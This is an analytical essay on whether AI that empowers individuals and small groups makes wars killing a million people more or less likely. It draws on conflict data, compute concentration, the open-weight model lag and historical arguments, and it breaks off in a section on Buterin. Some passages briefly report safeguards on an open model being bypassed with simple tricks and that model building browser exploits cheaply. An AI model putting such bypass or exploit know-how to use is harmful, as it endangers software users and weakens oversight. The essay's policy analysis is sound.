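# Does Spreading AI Capability to Individuals and Small Groups Make Catastrophic Conflict More or Less Likely?

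## What does the thesis claim, and what counts as catastrophic conflict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer technical questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and anyone who pays for a subscription or downloads a model can use one. A single person can therefore do some of the work that used to take a staff. This is an example of decentralization of capability, a rise in what individuals and small groups can do without the help or permission of a large organisation. People disagree about how it will affect war. States, using their armies, tax offices and arms factories, have fought most of the largest wars, so some people expect a technology that moves power away from such organisations to make large wars rarer. Others expect it to increase the number of people who could start a catastrophe, or cause one on their own.

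Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on advanced AI and war has dealt almost exclusively with the great powers and paid much less attention to civil wars, proxy wars and armed groups. But the dispute over spreading AI capability is largely about small actors, meaning individuals, cells, armed groups and firms that do not govern a state.

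### One premise, two arguments

The hopeful view, "the thesis" for short, is that empowering individuals and flattening hierarchies lowers the risk of large-scale conflict. Its steps are these:

1. AI raises what small actors can do.
2. This weakens large hierarchies, states above all.
3. Large hierarchies are what make the worst wars possible.
4. So the worst wars become rarer.

The rival argument is that AI increases what small actors can do, including killing on a large scale, so more people have the means to cause a catastrophe and sooner or later one of them will.

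Both arguments start from the premise that AI makes individuals more capable, so evidence for that premise does not favour either one. The claim that stronger individuals mean weaker hierarchies does not follow from this premise alone. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because managing people inside a firm can cost less than contracting with strangers outside it. Building on this, an essay in the magazine City Journal argues that AI cuts both costs so far that some organisations grow past any historical limit, because software does the coordinating, while others break up into individuals and small groups with the abilities of an institution. If that is right, the smallest and largest actors both gain power, and a world of powerful individuals could still contain states able to fight a world war.

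The claim about the worst wars is that they require a large hierarchy. Someone who holds the rival view can accept that this has been true so far in history, but reply that AI may remove the requirement by giving a few people a way to commit mass killing that never existed before.

The "sooner or later" claim rests on arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has one chance in 10,000 of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent a year. If a million people get the means, and each has one chance in a million of using them in a given year, a hundredth of a government's chance, then the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent a year. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the million act independently, that the means work, and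 that nobody watches them or builds defences. A defender of the thesis has to dispute those assumptions.

Both conclusions could be true, because wars between states could become rarer while attacks by small groups become deadlier. Experts seem to worry on both counts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and placed weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the centralization of power, among the five most severe.

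### Decentralization of what?

"Decentralization" covers at least three changes, which people conflate: the spread of capability, of political authority (who makes binding decisions, and over how large a territory), and of AI development (who trains and owns the models).

If one company trains a very capable AI model and sells access to fifty million people, each customer can do more than before without the backing of an employer or ministry. But development remains concentrated in one firm, and control over votes, courts and police has not changed. Even the gain in capability is provisional, because customers still need the company's permission to use the model. *Structured access* (2022), which discusses this way of offering AI, uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms to explain that users gain a freedom to use the technology but no power over how others use it. *AI Narrative Breakdown.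 A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes the access as leased, with the owner keeping control.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, fits the definition of decentralized capability much better. One firm may still have trained it, so development is just as concentrated, but the firm cannot take back the copies. Decentralizing development would spread the training too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and nations from losing economic and political influence. A government can decentralize political authority without AI by handing its police and tax powers to the provinces, which leaves private citizens able to do exactly what they could before. Conversely, a dictatorship could let its subjects use excellent AI tools while giving them no say in how they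 are governed.

*Democratising AI* (2023) similarly separates the democratisation of AI use, development, profits and governance. It concludes that spreading use or development is valuable only insofar as it serves the interests of the people it affects, who may prefer restrictions.

The thesis holds that spreading AI capability leads to weaker states. For that to happen, a change in what people can do has to become a change in who governs. Political scientists know a good deal about fragmentation, the division of political or military control among more, smaller or weaker units. Their findings apply to AI only to the extent that the first change produces the second.

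### The monopoly on violence

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished the state from other organisations by its means rather than its ends. He defined it as the body that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force within its borders. His definition depends on legitimacy, but practical control over force matters more to how many people die, so "monopoly on violence" here means a state's ability to stop others from using organised force on its territory. A government that everyone considers rightful but that cannot disarm a militia does not have this monopoly.

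The classic case for such a monopoly comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose argument in *Leviathan* is almost the reverse of the thesis. Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, whether by stealth or by joining with others. Equal ability gives everyone equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each then fears the other and has reason to strike first. Without a common power to keep them all in awe, they live in a war of every man against every man, by which Hobbes meant a standing readiness to fight more than the fighting itself. He thought the only remedy was for everyone to give up the right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly.

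Hobbes anticipated the obvious objection that rulers threaten one another just as individuals do. He compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed at one another and spies on their neighbours. But he thought this caused less misery than the liberty of individuals, because kings in that posture still protect their subjects' work. He wrote in the seventeenth century, before governments could conscript and arm whole populations, and a supporter of the thesis can reasonably question whether his judgement still holds after the twentieth century.

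The monopoly also depends on people, which AI could change. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, written in a personal capacity on a blog of the AI company OpenAI, Ball (2026) points out that the monopoly has always consisted of soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation rulers needed. Autonomous systems may let a state use force without that cooperation. Ball sees this concentration of power as the larger danger, but also rejects radical decentralization because a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions has not struck the right balance either.

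### The million-death threshold

Catastrophic conflict here means deliberate violence that kills at least a million people, whether in a war or in an attack by a small group. The threshold is a convention, but others have used similar ones. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel more than a million deaths as one mark of a catastrophic outcome. Their other marks included more than 100 billion US dollars in losses and damage to institutions on the scale of a civilisation, so the probabilities their experts gave for "catastrophic" harm are not probabilities of a million deaths. UnHerd describes a 400-dollar bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. That bet covered accidents, which the definition here excludes, and "casualties" usually includes the sick and injured as well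 as the dead.

Forecasters often set a far higher threshold. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, with extinction as a separate question. The Institute kept the 10 per cent threshold in a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Today that would be more than 800 million people, and no war of the past two centuries came near it. A threshold of a million deaths lets us test the thesis against the historical record, while a 10 per cent threshold would leave little to go on except theory.

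Catastrophic conflict here can include an attack by a small group, even if it is not a war, mostly because excluding such attacks would decide the question in the thesis's favor by definition. The rival argument is that people who command no army and hold no territory will commit mass killings, and a count of wars would leave out all of those deaths. For the same reason, the ​definition also covers a government's massacre of its own unarmed civilians.

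### How the data sort violence

The standard figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. It sorts organised violence into three non-overlapping categories, each with a minimum of 25 deaths in a calendar year.

A state-based conflict is a fight over government or territory in which at least one side is the government of a state. It becomes a war when it causes 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year, including any civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. A non-state conflict is a fight between organised armed groups, none of them a government, such as rival drug cartels. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 75 of these in 2025. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or a formally organised group.

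Small actors appear in all three categories, and the same group can appear in more than one. UCDP's *al-Qaida* entry classifies the September 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, which killed 2,753 civilians, as one-sided violence, while the group's wider fight with the US government is a state-based conflict. The count of battle deaths therefore excludes the deadliest act of that fight on American soil.

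UCDP's categories also seem to leave out lone attackers and cells that stay anonymous, because a group must have announced a name to count as "formally organised". UCDP treats biological weapons as arms, so a named group that released a pathogen among civilians would enter the data, but an unnamed individual who did the same and killed a million people apparently would not. The historical series are good evidence about states and rebels, but because of these definitions they provide almost no evidence about the kind of event that most worries the thesis's critics.

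### How often against how bad

Suppose that over a decade one world has ten wars that each kill 5,000 people, and another has a single war that kills 500,000. The first has ten times as many wars but a tenth of the deaths. Which is more peaceful depends on whether we measure how often wars happen (frequency) or how large they become (severity), and an argument that switches between the two without saying so can mislead. Real conflicts also differ greatly in size. Uppsala University's *UCDP* recorded 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, and the one between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths.

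Neither imaginary world contains a catastrophic conflict, since even the large war stops at half a million deaths. The thesis concerns the rate at which conflicts reach a million deaths, which is the number of conflicts multiplied by the share that grow that large. If there are 50 conflicts a year and one in 5,000 reaches a million deaths, the expected rate is one catastrophe a century. If power then fragments and there are 500 conflicts a year, each a quarter as likely to grow that large, the rate rises to two and a half a century. So even if wars become smaller on average, the rate falls only if the chance of a conflict reaching a million deaths falls by a larger factor than the number of conflicts rises.

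Kempkey and colleagues use a similar product for attacks by small groups, in which expected harm equals the rate of attempts times the share that succeed times the severity of a success. They judge that AI help with planning will probably increase attempts and successes, but that greater severity is only a realistic possibility because an attacker still has to carry out the physical work. They note that these judgements concern the direction of a change, not its size.

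Severity is also much harder to observe than frequency. Deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Suppose one world has ten small wars every year that together kill 50,000 people, while another has no small wars but a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills 20 million. The second world loses an average of 200,000 people a year, four times as many. Yet it has about a 74 per cent chance of going any given thirty years without a war death, so anyone comparing the two over that period would most likely conclude, wrongly, that the second was safer.

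## Is AI spreading power to small actors or concentrating it?

The thesis rests on the claim that AI makes small actors more capable and the assumption that stronger individuals mean weaker states. But "more capable" can refer to absolute or relative capability. Absolute capability is what an actor can do at all, such as write a working program, translate a technical manual or plan a supply route. Relative capability is what the actor can do against an opponent with the same technology. A militia that plans its ambushes with AI has gained in absolute terms, but it may still be worse off than before if the army hunting it uses AI to go through drone footage and intercepted calls.

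The thesis requires small actors to gain capability relative to states, because a state that gains as fast as its challengers keeps its power over them. The rival argument often requires only a gain in absolute capability, since someone who wants to kill a million people does not have to be stronger than the government, only to get past its defences once. So if AI spreads abilities widely without closing the gap between small actors and large ones, that would weaken the thesis but not the rival argument.

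### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper over time, because chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of who benefits, adapting earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on learning from less data. They write performance as

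p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is spending on computing power for training, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and it helps the biggest spenders too.

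Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold rise in spending or efficiency adds one point of performance, and that efficiency improves tenfold a year. A company that spends a billion dollars scores 9 and a group that spends a million scores 6, so only the company has a capability that requires 9 points. Three years later, the same spending gives the group 9 points and the company 12. The group now has the capability, but it still trails the company by 3 points.

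How much those three points matter depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy for about two decades, so a better program adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up. In zero-sum contests, a small lead can matter a lot, as when a slightly faster trader takes the profit everyone else was chasing. War probably includes both kinds of task. Recognising a vehicle in a satellite photograph may have a ceiling, while outguessing an enemy who is also using AI may not.

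The model makes simplifying assumptions, and dropping them has opposite effects on the gap between large and small actors. It holds everyone's spending constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about 4.6 million dollars in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million by 2023. Few small groups could match that spending, so the gap widened. The model also assumes that actors can use only what they train themselves, but an open-weight release gives people free access to an AI model that was very expensive to train.

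### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured this lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on an index of test results. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of its own findings, gives similar average lags of around three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

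Those numbers may make open models look stronger than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests, some public and some private. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more accurate.

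For conflict, skill at breaking into computers matters more than a general score, and the lag in that skill is also longer than three months. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the best open model and matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months by mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the long attack. Nobody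 was defending the simulated networks, so the results do not show how these models would do against an alert opponent.

Restricting access to a new AI model gave defenders a real but short head start in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the independent measurements of the lag fit their account.

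Some models that anyone can download are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Most individuals who want to use the model will have to rent it from someone with suitable machines. Smaller models fit on a consumer card, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that these matched the best closed models from a year earlier or less. People can therefore run capable AI without depending on any company, but it may be up to a year behind the best closed models.

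### What one person can now do

The cost of a given AI capability is falling quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology in history. Open models lower prices further. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated networks cost roughly $85 with the closed models and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. A run with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19, but that model made less progress.

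People are using AI to do work that once took teams. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

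Both projects were rewrites, so the old program showed what the new one should do. An inventor or a rebel has no such model to copy. GitHub's AI bill also came to about 120,000 dollars, which is cheap next to a team's salaries but far more than most people could pay for a private project. The projects show that AI lets one person do much more with an organisation's money.

A small budget can still be enough to attack software effectively. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about 1,000 dollars each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users. In such a case, having a better model than the attacker does not help a defender who is slow to deliver fixes.

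### Who holds the computing power

Raschka's comparison covers only models on public sale, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before selling it, an open model that looks three months behind is actually six months behind. Companies do hold back their strongest systems or choose who gets them, as with Mythos Preview, so individuals can measure only how far open models trail the best model on sale.

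Data centres are easier to count than secret AI models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site in New Carlisle, in the United States, as the largest AI data centre as of November 2026. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Another site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has an estimated planned cost of 58 billion dollars. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, no cell or militia could pay for such a site, and few governments could easily spend that much on one.

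Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under their owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI also judges that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers, although their share is growing. Much of the rest serves advertising systems, search engines and the owners' other business customers. The big companies can therefore decide who else gets the computing power they do not use themselves, which would matter a great deal in a conflict.

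Even large states are short of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle-sized powers will never catch up if progress keeps requiring enormous amounts of computing power and AI starts to speed up its own development. Under those conditions, a guerrilla movement would have even less chance of catching up.

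Computing power is needed to train AI models, and it also limits how many AI agents an actor can run. An agent is a copy of a model working through a task, and every copy needs chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Actors with more money can run more of them. If a person spends $1,000 a month on agents and a government spends $1 billion, the government can run a million times as many. They will not be a million times as useful, because some jobs are hard to divide among agents, but searching millions of lines of software for flaws and watching a population both divide well.

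Big organisations are already buying AI at scale. In *Coding-agent spending by OpenAI researchers is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured the growth of the company's internal use at the prices an outside customer would pay. The world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in a year (Li, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*), but demand appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers after three days because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). In such a shortage, the people with the most money or their own chips are likely to be served best.

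None of this means that governments are gaining power. Firms count as small actors too, even one as large as OpenAI. Segal thinks AI companies could cut a weak state off from computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or regulation. US private investment in AI exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024, while Washington spent about 3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. But states have other means of pressure. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as the US military was using its model. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Companies may therefore take power from some governments while strengthening others, and a few people controlling very large numbers of agents might even seize a government, but neither outcome would flatten hierarchies.

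### Mainframe, tank or musket?

In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Mainframes were huge, expensive machines made by companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists thought that small, cheap computers could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak would like AI to take a similar path, but he thinks scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into it, favour ever larger systems. He worries that concentration of power could be the default.

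Barak denies that this is inevitable, because people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy. This seems right about rules on access, but is harder to apply to the economics. For example, a law can stop a company from refusing customers, but it doesn't make a data centre affordable. The mainframe comparison is also incomplete, because the best AI systems are growing even as AI of a fixed standard gets smaller and cheaper, much as computers did. A hobbyist with a graphics card has something like the personal computer Barak hopes for, but nothing close to the computing power of the data centre at New Carlisle.

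Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, had asked a similar question a year earlier in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). He borrowed George Orwell's contrast between weapons that favour despots, such as tanks, and weapons that favour ordinary people, such as muskets. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI looked to Stanley like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a model. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope it would be more like a musket, because more companies could build models and people could do useful work with models on their own machines. He thought much would still depend on design and policy, as it did with the photocopier, which helped Soviet dissidents but can also mark each page so that the authorities can trace it.

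Stanley proposed watching the cost of training, the quality of models that run on local hardware, and the health of open models. By late 2026 the cost of training the best models still favoured the largest companies. Local models were useful but lagged behind the best ones. Open models were thriving, but only because a few companies kept giving them away. Krywko suggests that Moonshot releases its model partly for commercial reasons, since other organisations can then run it on their own machines. If giving models away stopped making business sense, small actors would keep the models they had and fall further behind each month. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests the gap could also widen because closed developers may learn directly from their users' feedback.

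The musket comparison has one important flaw, which is that AI agents do not each need a person to operate them. A soldier could fire only one musket at a time, so a rich army needed men as well as money, and a crowd of armed citizens could match it. A state or company with enough chips can add millions of AI agents without recruiting anyone.

### What people can copy and what they cannot

Models spread easily because one person can download a copy without taking it from anyone else. The same is true of most of what a model provides, such as technical knowledge, software, translations, plans and advice. Chips, power stations, factories and land are different, because when one party holds them, another does not. AI may help a small group find a supplier or design a part, but the group still has to pay for the goods, move them and protect them from the police. The evidence therefore supports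 the claim that AI makes small actors more capable, but gives little support to the claim that it weakens states.

States depend heavily on things that people cannot copy, such as control of territory. A government that controls its territory can tax what is there, arrest people and cut off a data centre's electricity. An insurgent with an excellent AI planner still has to take territory from the government, which probably has AI planners of its own and more computers to run them on.

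Cyberattacks are the main exception so far, because they can do damage without a factory or an army. A state that patches its systems quickly can use stronger AI models to find flaws before attackers do. But a small group, even one in another country, can attack a state that runs old software and patches it slowly.

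## Why might spreading capability prevent large wars?

People who think giving individuals more power would make large wars rarer mainly argue that cheap weapons let ordinary people resist their rulers, that governments need the public's cooperation to fight large wars, and that nobody attempts conquest when every possible victim can fight back.

### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The contrast between muskets and tanks that Stanley applied to AI comes from Orwell's October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. Orwell thought the most urgent question about the new bomb was how hard it was to make, and that people were neglecting it. He argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to produce, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Gunsmiths almost anywhere could make a musket, which he thought had made the American and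 French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complicated but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers then reduced the number of states that could wage war on the grand scale, by his count to five in 1939 and three in 1945. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

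Before the atomic bomb appeared, a rumour held that once physicists had split the atom, almost anyone could have a devastating weapon, even a lone lunatic in a laboratory. In fact, the bomb took an enormous industrial effort to build. Orwell therefore expected two or three super-states to own it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and rule everyone else. He thought this would probably end large wars, but leave a "peace that is no peace" and an order as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have returned the world to barbarism, or ended national sovereignty and the police state.

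Both sides of the dispute can quote Orwell's essay. A supporter of the thesis can cite its remarks on the musket and the end of the police state, and a critic can cite those on the lunatic and barbarism. But in the essay, the weapon that ends large wars is expensive. Orwell did not claim that a cheap bomb would bring peace, so a supporter has to add a further step, perhaps that nobody can organise a war of millions without a centralised state.

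Cheap weapons have also armed governments. In *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, Hariri and Wingender recount the sociologist Stanislav Andreski's argument that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and that conscription then pushed rulers to grant political rights. If Andreski was right, the rifles that helped ordinary people gain those rights also gave states the mass armies that fought the First World War.

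Orwell's rule about despotism has some statistical support. In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Hariri and Wingender traced the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they report that autocracies with more advanced arms than the typical autocracy were only half as likely to become democracies as others at the same level of income. They argue this is because a small loyal force with modern weapons can hold off a large crowd. The history of cheap weapons fits the rule less well. A reader commenting on the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and asked where the democracy was. All this evidence concerns who rules a country, and a country can become freer without becoming less likely to fight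 a large war.

### The argument from consent

Governments fight large wars with other people's labour. From this, a supporter of the thesis can argue as follows:

1. A war that kills millions takes vast numbers of soldiers, workers and taxpayers.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, or demand something in return.
3. Most of them stand to lose from a war, so they will often refuse.
4. The more people can do without an employer or a ministry, the more easily they can refuse.

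Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that ordinary people oppose war because they are the ones most likely to suffer its losses. AI would make it easier for them to refuse, because someone who can earn a living, reach an audience and organise others with the help of software has less to fear from doing so.

There is good evidence that governments have had to bargain for cooperation. Ticchi and Vindigni argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that a mass army fights well only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, which gives rulers a reason to offer them the vote. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using data on countries where some men still lacked the vote. The data cover 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the vote to more men. In a state without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about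 1.5 per cent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, whom these states did not draft, which fits the idea that men gained the vote in return for military service. The study found no effect on other democratic reforms or on coups.

But governments gave people more political rights in order to go on fighting. In 1917 Canada needed conscripts for the First World War, but conscription lacked popular support. Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses. The public's bargaining power won people a share in politics, but Canada stayed in the war.

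Research on conscription offers little evidence that governments are slower to start fights when they need the public to take part. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) reviews surveys showing that people in democracies are less willing to support a war if conscripts will fight it, so Kant seems to have been right that the public is more reluctant when it must do the fighting. But across 177 states from 1816 to 2011, Margulies found that those with conscription were no less likely to start military disputes, and the results were no more favourable to Kant's view among democracies alone. States with a larger share of their population in uniform started more disputes. Conscription did seem to restrain states with more than about 4 per cent of their people under arms, but the average is below 1 per cent. For the United States, the model's estimated chance of starting a dispute involving force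 is 22 per cent a year with volunteers and 24.5 per cent with a draft, a difference well within the margin of error.

These results do not prove that mass armies make states aggressive, because a government that expects a war will also recruit more soldiers. Most of the disputes were also much smaller than a war that kills a million people, and consent might matter only when a government wants to fight on that scale. But the evidence from the largest mobilizations is discouraging. Margulies lists only eight countries that ever had more than a tenth of their population in uniform, including Britain and France in the world wars and Germany in 1918. All eight relied on conscription, and enough people complied to fill their armies.

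*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* agrees with the historical half of the argument, that the major wars of the last two centuries became major only because they could motivate great efforts on both sides. It argues that this probably won't last, partly because, as Ball argued, autonomous weapons do not need soldiers' cooperation. Automated factories may also keep producing weapons for an unpopular government, and surveillance may make dissenters easy to find and kill. The need for mass armies was already falling before anyone could build such machines. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth.

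Suppose a hypothetical country of 12 million adults needs 10 million of them for a war effort. If 3 million refuse, the government cannot fight. If machines then take over 80 per cent of the work, it needs only 2 million people and can draw them from the 9 million who are willing. The refusers may have become far more capable in the meantime, but the government no longer needs them. The argument from consent therefore depends on how much governments need people, and making individuals more capable does not settle that.

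Conquerors may still need the consent of the people they conquer. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that occupation is the hard part of conquest, because a conqueror gains little from a modern economy unless its people accept the new government, and no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population. The reader made an exception for a conqueror willing to kill or drive out everyone who lives there. Another reader replied that an attacker may only want to destroy an enemy's missiles, shipyards and engineers. So the need for consent could deter a war for profit, but it would do little to stop an attacker who plans to bomb and leave, or one who plans to exterminate the population, who is the most likely to kill a million people.

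### Nobody strong enough to conquer

According to the argument from balance, rulers attempt conquest when they think they are likely to win with acceptable losses. If many others are strong enough to make the losses too high, no ruler expects such a victory, so none attempts conquest. States have long reasoned this way about one another, and the thesis extends this reasoning to towns, communities and individuals.

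Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026) describes an online meeting where the technologist Brian von Herzen made this case. He compared the big AI companies to colonists landing in America with guns, and said the question was whether to arm the Native Americans. He thought communities should run good AI models on their own machines so that they can "bring a gun to a gunfight". The moderator, Metta Spencer, asked how this would help if someone used an open model to engineer a lethal strain of Ebola and released it in Toronto, since an AI in the local library would not stop the virus.

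Von Herzen and Spencer worried about different enemies. Von Herzen's colonist wants land and obedience, so the venture is less attractive when people can fight back. Spencer's poisoner wants nothing the victims could withhold, and may be impossible to identify. A balance of power deters the colonist but may have no effect on the poisoner.

They also disagreed about what to learn from nuclear weapons. Von Herzen noted that graduate students understand the physics of the bomb, yet safeguards have kept bombs rare. He wanted similar safeguards on synthetic biology rather than restrictions on AI models. Spencer replied that the real barrier is the scarcity of nuclear material, and that nothing comparable restricts a model once its weights are public. Von Herzen's argument is stronger for biology, where an attacker still has physical work to do, while Spencer's is stronger for hacking. But von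 Herzen's safeguards would require inspecting laboratories and suppliers everywhere, and according to the thesis, the states that would do this will grow weaker.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, has made a similar case in the Wall Street Journal, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies that strategists spent careers working on a stable nuclear balance between two main players, and this balance would have 8.3 billion. Even if a stable balance exists, the world might suffer great damage before reaching it. Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, and concludes that the strategy cannot be very reliable for cyberattacks either. That inference seems too quick, because defenders can use AI to patch their software. But the exception for biological threats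 is a large one, because engineered disease is among the most likely ways for a few people to kill a million.

### Buterin's condition

Vitalik Buterin, a careful advocate of spreading power, does not believe that it brings safety by itself. He created Ethereum, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose people long lived largely outside any state.

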